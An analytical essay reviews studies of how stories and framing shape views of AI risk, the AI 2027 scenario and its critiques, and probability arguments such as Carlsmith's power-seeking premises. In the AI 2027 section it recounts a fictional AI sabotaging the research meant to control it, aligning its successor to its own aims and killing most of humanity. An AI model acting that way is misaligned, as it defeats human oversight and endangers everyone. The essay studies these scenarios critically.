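Critics often object to language that describes AI as if it were a person, for example by saying that a model "thinks" or "decides". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such wording changes how people see AI. They gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles about either recommendation systems or the models behind chatbots, written with or without human-like descriptions of AI. Before and after reading, participants answered questions such as who is to blame for harm, whether people will lose control of AI, and whether it will replace doctors and teachers. The researchers excluded people who did badly on a reading test, which left 815 participants.

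The wording made little or no difference. When the researchers combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. A small effect could still build up over years of reading such language.

Another 97 of the 815 instead read a "Doomsday" packet of published articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. Hou and colleagues report these results as Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses. A factor of 10 in favour of a change means the data are ten times as likely if views changed as if they didn't.

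- The factor for taking a less positive view of AI's effect on society was about 147,000.
- For losing confidence in safety testing it was about 37.
- On the replacement of human workers, the data favoured no change by a factor of 7.
- On losing control of AI, they were inconclusive.

So the readers became gloomier about AI in general but did not clearly change their minds about one of the most dramatic dangers. Part of the shift on safety testing could come from the survey itself, because it used different questions on that topic before and after the reading, and the Doomsday group had no comparison group of its own. The question about AI's effect on society was the same both times.

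#### A story about your own life

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps each person write a story based on her own circumstances, whereas most messages tell everyone the same story. The participant first describes her circumstances. The system uses them to invent the start of an event, predict how it would affect her and draft a plot, and then suggests phrases as she writes.

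The researchers tried this on two subjects unrelated to AI risk. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the personal story had the participant waiting 14 months to see a specialist because of cuts to medical training. In the other, with 894, an attack on satellites disrupted the participant's daily life. Some participants instead read an expert's story on the same subject, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows how much more the personal story changed people than each alternative did, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

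| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk feels, against the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk feels, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for policy, against the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for policy, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

An effect of 0.36 would move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 64th percentile. Both experiments made the risk feel closer by nearly the same amount, but support for policy rose much more in the one about satellites. People who knew little about science funding changed their views on policy the most, while those who knew more hardly changed theirs.

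The process does not estimate how likely the event is. The system can be set up for any scenario, and Ashkinaze and colleagues include one in which gravity stops working. People tend to judge an event likely when they can easily imagine it, so a tool like this could make millions of people at once feel that an unlikely AI catastrophe or paradise is close. It could equally help them take seriously a likely danger that they had never experienced.

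#### Experts and campaigners

People who already know the subject seem harder to sway. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and gave each one of four readings. These included an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a *WIRED* article that didn't mention extinction. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the vivid account had no more effect than the others. One expert complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Only 87 people reached the final questions, about 22 per reading, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect.

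Changing people's opinions is also easier than getting them to act. When Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, and jobs and children were the strongest. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They also report that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers carried stories of suicides linked to chatbots. This fits Ward's finding about identifiable victims. However, the team are campaigners looking for messages that mobilise people, and those messages may not describe the largest risk.

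### An hour with a persuasive speaker

A live event can change people's views more than a headline can, at least for an evening. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, discussed objections for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on the 89 of about 180 attendees who answered the same survey before and after the event.

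Survey respondents estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies carry on largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, and the median rose from 50% to 70% by moving up just one range, from the middle of 40–60% to the middle of the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 respondents, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher answer the second time and 6 gave a lower one.

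| Familiarity with the subject | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One further person had heard nothing about the subject before.)

Newcomers moved the most, as they did in the science-funding experiment. The fall among experts comes from two people. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers, by 0.8 on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people were updating their beliefs, but a good speaker who persuaded them would produce the same link. An hour is a short time to become much more confident about a question on which specialists disagree so widely.

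The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, and they were already far more worried than AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. The survey had no comparison group that heard a different talk or no talk. Some people may have felt they ought to give a higher number after the talk, and nobody asked them again a month later. Soares, the speaker, co-wrote the book and is one of the survey report's two authors. The survey is useful evidence about how an argument made in person affects newcomers, but it provides little evidence about fiction, because Soares was making a case that his audience could question.

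### Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

Many critics fear that dramatic stories about the future draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about current harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

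Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't consistently reduce worry about present harms, and in the first experiment that worry rose by 0.18 points. The best evidence for the critics came from the second experiment, where people rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result fell just short of significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run, and it didn't appear in the third and largest experiment. In every group of the third experiment, people thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

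A few headlines can't show what years of coverage do. The critics' main complaint is about governments. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026) that AI companies talk about extinction to avoid regulation, and that their claims rely more on *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* than on facts. He points out that in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the words of an open letter about extinction, praised the companies' voluntary rules moments later, and within months pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

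His evidence is the order of events, which also fits other explanations. Von der Leyen could have taken the warning seriously and still wanted lighter rules for economic reasons. The headline experiments don't refute his explanation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, observes that they are evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

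Trippenbach and colleagues credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with changing public opinion and policy on nuclear weapons. They think it worked because the danger was already familiar. Everybody had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. Nobody remembers an AI takeover, so a film about one would have less to build on. This explanation is plausible, though one film isn't enough to test it. It also suggests that a story's influence depends on what its audience already remembers, and memory is a poor guide to new dangers.

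### What fiction is good for

A story can introduce a possibility that nobody had thought of. People give too little credence to futures that nobody has described, and describing futures is part of a novelist's work. The science fiction writer Frederik Pohl passed on the idea that a good story should predict the traffic jam and not just the car. An engineer in 1890 could have drawn a car, but it takes a different kind of thinking to see that so many people would buy one that the roads would jam.

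Yudkowsky replies that borrowed stories stop people from using their own imaginations. Some AI specialists have a similar worry. One interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the wonderful stories in books about superintelligence make the subject easy to talk about but don't show that the greatest risk lies there. A reader can avoid some of this by separating a claim from its story before judging it. For example, she might take the claim "a military gives an AI system control of its nuclear weapons" from *The Terminator*, ignore the time travel and the robot assassin, and look for evidence about what real militaries are doing.

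*The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) proposes going further and turning stories into experiments. Researchers would place people in a simulation of a technology that doesn't exist yet, change one feature at a time and measure what people do. The aim is to learn about a technology's effects while it is still easy to change, because by the time those effects are obvious, laws and habits have usually grown up around it.

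The researchers began with driverless cars, asking people from 2016 onwards whom a car should save when a crash is unavoidable. As citizens, people wanted cars that would save the most lives, but as buyers they wanted cars that would protect their passengers. A later version, the Moral Machine, collected over 40 million decisions from around the world. According to Rahwan and colleagues, such work has informed policy recommendations and some legislation. Other researchers had people play cooperation games with software agents, and found that people cooperated less with a well-meaning machine than with a person because they felt it was acceptable to exploit the machine. Such dealings with machines seemed remote about a decade ago, but companies now use AI agents to deal with their customers.

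Rahwan and colleagues admit that their method has an unusual weakness. Psychologists normally ask whether a laboratory result holds in the real world, but these experiments simulate a future that may never happen. People are also bad at predicting their own feelings, even in situations they know well, and researchers still have to choose which future to simulate. An experiment on driverless cars can show how people would behave if such cars were common, but researchers need other evidence to predict whether or when that will happen.

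## Was AI 2027 a forecast or a story, and what was it good for?

AI 2027 is a story about the arrival of superintelligence, accompanied by a set of forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published it online in April 2025. The story follows a fictional company called OpenBrain roughly month by month, and a panel beside the text tracks figures such as the company's computing power.

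AI 2027 began as the sequel to a blog post. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", an imagined history of AI from 2022 to 2026. The think tank CFG describes it as a single vignette, unlike the sets of alternative scenarios that energy companies and climate scientists produce. Kokotajlo promised to continue the story, but then took a job at OpenAI, where he couldn't speculate so freely in public. After leaving in 2024 he founded the AI Futures Project to write the rest, according to Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* on the blog Astral Codex Ten. People who worked on the sequel rate the 2021 post favorably. Alexander thinks someone who missed its date could take it for a garbled but reasonable history of the years that followed, and the AI Futures Project says on its website that the post held up well.

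Kokotajlo wrote AI 2027 with Eli Lifland, a highly ranked competitive forecaster, and Thomas Larsen. Romeo Dean worked part-time on the forecasts of computing power and security, and Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, as Lifland explained in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI risk. Three other supporting forecasts cover timelines, the goals an AI might acquire, and "takeoff", the period between the automation of coding and superintelligence. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander complains that many readers missed these forecasts, which he thinks turn a cool story into a contribution to research.

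### One story, two endings

Through 2025 and 2026, OpenBrain's systems get better at programming and start to speed up its research. In early 2027 they almost fully automate coding. China steals the company's best model, which leaves China and the United States only months apart. Each generation of AI then helps build a better one, and within about a year OpenBrain has a system far beyond the best humans at every mental task.

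Along the way the systems develop their own goals. Staff notice signs that an AI is sabotaging the research meant to keep it under control, and somebody leaks a memo about it to the *New York Times*. A committee of officials and company leaders has to vote on whether to slow down.

In one ending, the oversight committee votes to keep racing. The AI designs its successor to share its aims, and governments and companies hand it more and more of their work. In 2028, robots begin building factories that make more robots. The United States and China agree to let a jointly designed AI manage their rivalry, without realising that both countries' systems are misaligned. In 2030, the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon.

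In the other ending, the committee votes to slow down. OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI, and the new system does what its makers intend. The authors considered the race more likely. They wrote the second ending partly because they worried that having only one would make them look too certain, and partly to find out what success would require. They tried for some time to write a version in which humanity survives even if making AI safe takes longer than two or three months. Lifland told AXRP that they couldn't find one that seemed realistic, because it needed political assumptions that were so hard to believe. In the ending they published, OpenBrain has only a few months to test its new system, and humanity is fairly lucky that it works.

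### Which parts did the authors believe?

Lifland says he and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. On the big questions, such as whether the AI would be misaligned and how far the government would get involved, they wrote roughly what they thought most likely. Then they filled in details they knew were improbable. They thought there was perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that the AI would acquire the particular goals it has in the story. Many of them put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at close to 50%, and Lifland puts it lower. Alexander doubts that robots would arrive as quickly as they do in the story. In the Second World War, Ford was producing a bomber an hour three years after the American government asked it for a factory. In AI 2027, superintelligent systems convert industry on a comparable scale in about one year.

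Choosing the most likely event at every step wouldn't have produced a realistic story either. Suppose an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month. The best guess for any one month is that it won't happen, so an author who always writes the best guess will describe two uneventful years. But the chance of at least one such event in 24 months is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few surprises, though each additional one would have given critics something else to call far-fetched.

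The year in the title was Kokotajlo's median for AGI when the team began writing in 2024. By publication, his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was around 2031. Nearly everyone on the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely single years, or close to it. Like the invented forecaster with her lopsided table, someone can call 2027 the most likely year and still expect AGI to come later, without contradiction.

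In the story's first footnote, the authors did explain that the scenario showed "something like our mode" and that their medians were somewhat later. A commenter quotes the footnote in the discussion of *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, which also includes the explanation that it was too late to rewrite the whole story to take place a year later. Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is among those who have stressed the gap between mode and median.

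The title influenced readers more than the footnote did. Lifland said that people focused on the date far more than the team had anticipated. Some treated 2027 as the exact year the authors expected, and others were annoyed to learn that it wasn't their median. Journalists also attributed Lifland's figures to Kokotajlo, who was better known, even though Lifland's name was beside the graphs. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a clarification of its timelines, subtitled "Correcting common misunderstandings". The authors are partly to blame for the confusion, since they chose the title and introduced the scenario as their "best guess", which in ordinary English means what they expected to happen.

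### Does the storytelling do the work?

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that AI 2027 persuades readers through narrative technique rather than evidence. He notes that even Vice President JD Vance claimed to have read it, and he wishes people took it less seriously. He compares it to a Michael Crichton thriller, with graphs and citations that make fiction look like science. He thinks the story never adequately explains how anyone builds its AI systems, Agent-1 through Agent-5, each far more capable than the last. At awkward moments it cuts to the White House, and readers learn about Agent-3 through a briefing to the president.

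Lifland's account of how the team worked partly supports this complaint. They based the story's computing forecasts and the AI's goals on their research. But they finished the timelines and takeoff forecasts later, when moving the plot by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting. Those two forecasts influenced the spacing of some events, but mostly served to explain the team's reasoning. The story's date therefore came from Kokotajlo's earlier judgement rather than the published timelines model. He believed that AI mainly lacked the ability to carry out long tasks and that more training would supply it.

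*Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'*, written by a sympathetic reader, takes a similar view of the plot. It calls AI 2027 one of the most realistic scenarios the reader has read, with mostly sober steps from one scene to the next, but identifies three or four places where the plot introduces speculative technology. By June 2027, for example, most of OpenBrain's human researchers have nothing useful left to contribute. The reader finds that plausible, but would put it decades later.

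Marcus has a more specific doubt about Agent-2, which improves daily by learning from data that other AI systems generate. This works for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but nobody knows how to do it for questions such as how a 30% tariff would affect the world economy. The AI Futures team would reply that AI first needs only to automate coding and then AI research, after which it can look for ways to learn everything else, including economics. Lifland has since conceded part of the point and now expects that accounting properly for data shortages would push his dates back a bit.

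Marcus also objects that the authors never weigh alternatives, and here he is only half right. The goals forecast started as a list of competing hypotheses. The timelines appendix, which he calls thoughtful, contains estimates for superhuman coding that stretch beyond 2050, and only one of its three forecasts gives even odds of it by 2027. But somebody who reads only the story sees none of this. Both endings have superintelligence arriving at about the same time, and in neither does progress stall, so the choice between them tells a reader nothing about the authors' doubts on timing. (Marcus also gives each of eight steps a 5% chance and multiplies them, which at best yields a figure for this exact plot.)

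Some of his predictions can now be checked. He thought it unlikely that AI agents would be advancing AI research by the end of 2025. The authors accept that by then AI was helping a lot with coding but not much with the rest of AI research. He also expected systems like Agent-1 to remain glorified demonstrations for years. But by September 2025 one of them, Anthropic's Claude Code, was earning money at a rate of over $500 million a year.

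Last, he argues that AI 2027 backfires because it helps AI companies raise money by making superintelligence seem imminent, and encourages hawks in the US and China by dwelling on a race between them. Lifland thinks instead that it brought people into AI safety with a clearer idea of the danger. Each offers only an impression, and both effects could be real.

### A curve that runs to infinity

The most detailed criticism was of the timelines model, by a physicist who writes online as titotal and who went through its code. The model estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extends the trend in METR's task horizons until it reaches the level a superhuman coder would need.

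The answer depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes the same time, and another 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. The remaining 10% went to slower growth. In the superexponential version each doubling took 10% less time. If the first takes T months, then n doublings take:

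T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

With a first doubling of 4.5 months, ten doublings take 29 months and multiply the horizon by about a thousand. The next ten take 10 months, and the ten after that take less than 4. However many doublings we add, they never take more than 45 months in total, and at 45 months the horizon is infinite. The starting horizon hardly matters, because a system that could handle only tasks lasting a billionth of a second would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could handle an hour's work.

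Titotal thought this a strange curve to favour on so little evidence. The AI Futures team defends it in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. METR measures tasks by how long they take people, so an AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling can never reach. The team also argues that planning and noticing mistakes help with nearly all long tasks, so going from 100-year to 500-year tasks should require fewer new skills than going from one-minute to five-minute tasks. These are decent reasons to think the curve bends upwards eventually, but not to think it bends in 2026 rather than 2040. Lifland admits that the method's two biggest weaknesses are the choice of the curve's shape and the wide disagreement about how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. He has nevertheless become more confident that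 growth is superexponential, and now puts the probability at about 90%.

Other criticisms were about plain errors. The model fitted the past badly when run backwards, largely because of a bug in how it handled the speed-up from AI's help with research. The team had also publicised a graph that didn't match the model. They paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. The corrections, along with a few of the team's own improvements, moved the median arrival date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's inputs to the simpler method. The probability of one arriving by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

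The polished graphs made the date look more precise than it was, since it moved by 27 months when somebody checked the code. Still, a 30% chance is large for an event of this size. The corrected model supports the claim that a superhuman coder could arrive by the end of 2027, but no longer that it probably will.

The remaining disagreement is about what to do with such a model. Titotal thinks people shouldn't base life decisions on models that lack strong theory or testing against data, and recommends plans that would survive extreme uncertainty. The team agrees about the plans but thinks nobody can avoid making a forecast. Lifland's example is a person deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot now and pays off over decades. She might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving before she graduates and decide to go anyway. If she refuses to consider it, she is in effect assuming that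 AGI is far away. *The practical value of flawed models* takes a middle position, praising titotal's technical work but calling the philosophical conclusions overconfident.

Lifland is right that her decision involves a forecast, but it doesn't have to be this one. Titotal also drew several curves that fit METR's data about equally well but gave very different dates. The team liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited their own blog. If several curves fit, a careful person has reason to spread her credence across them and little reason to pick the one that comes with a story.

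### Asking what happens next

The team's better argument for writing stories, which has little to do with dates, is that they can test a plan. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends that anyone with a plan for advanced AI try to write a plausible scenario in which the plan makes things better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether everyone involved is doing what best serves their own interests. If someone isn't, the writer needs to explain why.

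Writing a scenario can show that a proposal is only a slogan or depends on a bad analogy. A supporter of "democratic, multinational development of AGI" may find, when she tries to describe the first year, that she has no idea who would do what. Someone who proposes retraining office workers displaced by AGI, as governments have often done in response to automation, has to say what jobs they would take. If they retrain for manual jobs, the writer has to work out how long AI researchers would take to solve robotics, because the new jobs may then disappear as well.

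The slogan "Beat China to AGI" doesn't help anyone decide what to do after winning. The team quotes the essayist Gwern, who asks what the winner would do with a one-year lead. The winner could pursue policies as different as sabotaging its rival's computers, negotiating, and simply enjoying the economic growth until the rival caught up.

Their most useful example comes from planning a scenario of how the American government ought to act. They wanted the United States and China to agree to pause development before either had a superhuman coder. This was easy to write, but the two countries had been racing, so each would gain by continuing in secret and would expect the other to try. A robust agreement would be much harder to reach without technology to verify that both sides were complying, and much of that technology didn't exist. By the time the leaders in the story were negotiating, it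 was too late to start inventing it. So the team went back and added an earlier crash programme for verification, modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to speed up Covid vaccines. They say this also changed their real policy priorities.

Dates made the gap much harder to miss, though a sharp critic might have spotted it without a story. A list of recommendations can include both "agree to a pause" and "fund verification research" without anyone noticing that the research has to come years before the pause. The failed attempts to write a safer slowdown ending for AI 2027 were informative in the same way, though less conclusively, because they may only show the limits of what a few people could imagine.

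One reader of the team's post objected that leaders often act from pride or on a whim, and cited President Trump's tariffs. The team had already written in a footnote that people don't always follow their interests, but that a scenario should explain why when they don't. That is reasonable, although a writer could make almost any plan work by appealing to a leader's whims.

The team also acknowledges several drawbacks. Stories take longer to read than a list of principles. They also hide how sure the author is of each part, because nobody wants to read "then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". Critics can waste their time on details that don't matter. Writing a plan out can make its author more confident while she is still confused about the parts she skipped. The team thinks the biggest drawback may be anchoring on a single scenario, since even the best guess available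 may not be very likely. They recommend checking plans against other plausible worlds, and mention the simulation heuristic as a reason authors may overrate their own stories.

Passing the test therefore isn't enough. The team compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. A client can reject a builder who has no blueprint, but having one doesn't mean he should get the contract.

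The AI 2027 team also hoped the scenario would prompt others to write rival futures, and ran a contest to encourage them. The results disappointed Lifland. Titotal contributed a scenario called "Slopworld" but said it wasn't a forecast. The team's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, appeared in July 2026. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, stress that it is a proposal, not a prediction.

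### How the story has fared

Because AI 2027 attaches dates to so many of its claims, people could start checking it almost at once. An outside check, *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025), appeared in July 2025, about three and a half months after AI 2027 was published. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the story's first year with what had happened.

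| Prediction for 2025 | In AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's revenue, as an annual rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | By October |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

They scored each numerical prediction by pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast, and found that events were moving at about 65% of the story's speed. They judged most of the non-numerical predictions to be on schedule. By July they had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90%.

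These grades depend on which predictions are included and how they are combined. In February, averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking the median 84%. The authors preferred to average over categories, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. For the August estimate they dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been especially slow. Part of the apparent acceleration since February may come from that change.

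A low score can also reflect an inaccurate starting estimate. The story's figures for how much AI was speeding up research were already too high in early 2025, because METR had not yet published the trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. The AI Futures Project now thinks AI was helping about as much in late 2025 as the project had originally assumed for the start of that year. The real progress made in between looks small when compared with the story.

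The story's political predictions have been less accurate. In the story, China "wakes up" in mid-2026, merges its AI projects and makes computing power a national priority. Lifland and colleagues see no sign that this has happened. They also concede that OpenBrain's security is better than the real companies'. They call their prediction of the public's interest in AI their largest error, though they suspect they chose a poor survey to measure it.

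Converting a grade into a date is simple arithmetic. In the story, takeoff runs from the start to the end of 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. But this calculation assumes that events follow the same course as the story, only more slowly. When Lifland and Kokotajlo allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the dates moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In August, Kokotajlo used the newer 75% figure to bring his forecast for automated coding forward by only one month, and he became slightly more confident in the forecast because other methods gave similar answers.

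The grades do count against some views, since AI 2027 would have scored far worse if AI had stalled in 2025. But most of what its authors have graded so far is progress in coding, revenue and computing power, which people with very different expectations could have predicted. The scores would be the same whether automated coding leads to superintelligence within a year or a shortage of chips for experiments stretches the process over a decade. Measuring the speed of progress also can't test whether a powerful AI would acquire aims of its own, or how a committee would vote if it did. The two endings share every prediction graded so far, so the grades don't favor either the ending in which humanity dies out or the one in which it survives.

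## Does counting the steps to catastrophe, or the routes to it, settle how likely it is?

The graded predictions in AI 2027 can't show which of its endings is more likely, so people have to use other arguments, and many rely on counting. Sceptics list the steps a catastrophe would need, multiply their probabilities and get a small number, while pessimists list the routes that lead to one, or the things that must go right to avoid one, and get a large number.

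*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes these two approaches. In a conjunctive model, a disaster requires all of several conditions, so it can't be more likely than the least likely of them. In a disjunctive model, any one condition is enough, so the disaster is at least as likely as the most likely of them. Both are simplifications, since a real disaster might result from A and B together, or from C alone.

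### Eight lottery tickets and six premises

Gary Marcus, whose other complaints about AI 2027 concern its storytelling, also tried to put a number on it. He supposed that the darker ending needs eight things to happen, such as a fix for AI's unreliability and a particular set of political choices. He gave each a 5% chance, which he considered generous, and assumed for simplicity that they were independent. Marcus compared them to lottery tickets that must all win:

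0.05⁸ ≈ 0.00000000004

That is about 4 in 100 billion, and he concluded that he was far more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

Marcus's result is tiny almost entirely because he uses a 5% chance for each of the eight steps. At 50% per step the result would be 0.4%, and at 80% it would be 17%. He doesn't defend the 5% for any particular step, and the steps can't be independent, because in the scenario each AI helps build the next. He also counts a late step as a failed one. Elsewhere in his essay he observes that one late step moves the whole timeline back, but a delay is a much weaker reason to think the ending will never happen than to think it will happen later.

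Better inputs would still give only the probability of one specific scenario. An insurer could calculate the chance that a house burns down because a cat knocks a candle onto a newspaper on a Friday night, but the result would be tiny and useless for pricing fire insurance.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith also multiplied probabilities, but for a whole class of outcomes. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he considered AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, they make and carry out plans, and they understand what they would gain by acquiring power over people. He estimated the chance of each of six premises by 2070, assuming that all the earlier ones hold.

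| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
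| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 5% |

None of these premises specifies a company, a year or a weapon. The ending of AI 2027 in which the race continues would satisfy all six, and so would thousands of stories that have almost nothing else in common with it. Each of these stories can be very improbable even when the chance that one of them happens is not tiny.

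The class still leaves out catastrophes in which people use obedient AI to do terrible things. It also leaves out some cases of power-seeking in which a premise fails, for example because scientists build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats 5% as a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI and would add a percentage point or two.

Carlsmith is unsure of this figure. Low estimates for every premise gave him a product of about 1%, and high estimates gave about 40%. He admits that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% with his mood, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Progress since then bears mostly on the first premise, which concerns timing. A reader who now treats that premise as certain and keeps Carlsmith's other five figures would get 7.9% instead of 5.1%, so even settling the timing would leave most of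 the disagreement unresolved.

### How splitting an event can make it look impossible

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He said Trump faced "six stages of doom". *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, lists them as free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of surviving each one, and six 50% chances multiplied together come to about 1.6%.

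By late March 2016, Trump had survived four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would survive the remaining two, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, put his chance at about 74%. Trump won the nomination. Silver later wrote, "We didn't just get unlucky: We made a big mistake," in an article quoted in Grindley's *Not Even Nate Silver Got Donald Trump Right*. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes a similar admission.

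One surprise can't show that 2% was wrong, because events with a 2% chance do happen. Yudkowsky concedes this in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, but he criticizes the 50% Silver gave for the last two stages. A Trump who had won the early primaries and outlasted most of his rivals was a much stronger candidate than the one Silver pictured in August, and Silver's figures don't reflect that. Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for making an event look unlikely by splitting it into stages and multiplying their probabilities. He thinks people who do this tend to make three mistakes.

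#### Conditioning too little

To estimate each probability in the product, a person has to assume that every earlier step has already happened. That is hard to do properly, because a run of surprises should change their whole picture of the world.

Suppose a reader thinks the world is equally likely to be careless or careful. Each of four steps towards a disaster has a 90% chance of happening in a careless world and a 10% chance in a careful one. Before any step has happened, the reader would give each one a 50% chance.

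| | Ignoring earlier steps | Assuming earlier steps happened |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Step 2 | 50% | 82% |
| Step 3 | 50% | 89% |
| Step 4 | 50% | 90% |
| All four | 6% | 33% |

If the first step happens, she should become 90% confident that she lives in the careless world, which makes the second step much more likely. The right-hand column gives the correct answer of about 33%, which is half of 0.9⁴ plus half of 0.1⁴. Multiplying four 50% chances gives only about 6%.

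#### Treating optional steps as required

There may be several ways to reach a stage, or ways to reach the final outcome that skip that stage. Yudkowsky doesn't think this mattered much in Silver's forecast, since a candidate can hardly skip the primaries. It matters more for AI, where someone who assumes a system must escape from its company's computers before it can do harm overlooks the possibility that the company will sell it to an army.

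#### Avoiding high numbers

People feel comfortable with probabilities near the middle and fear that 99% will sound arrogant. If they apply that caution to each step in a long list, the errors multiply.

Suppose a claim with a 90% chance of being true is split into 24 parts that must all be true. Someone who gives each part 95%, which already sounds very confident, ends up with 0.95²⁴, or 29%, and a sceptic who wants a lower number can add more steps. Getting back to 90% requires an average of about 99.6% for each part. Yudkowsky points out that people who know about overconfidence are especially vulnerable to this error. After Trump's first four wins, the market's 74% implied something like 90% for one of the remaining stages and 80% for the other, and a commentator who had offered those figures without a market to support them would have sounded rash.

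### Is it wrong to multiply?

The rule for multiplying the chances of two claims holds for any number of steps, and all three mistakes concern what people put into it. Yudkowsky therefore goes too far when he advises everybody against reasoning in this way, which he says he has never done himself.

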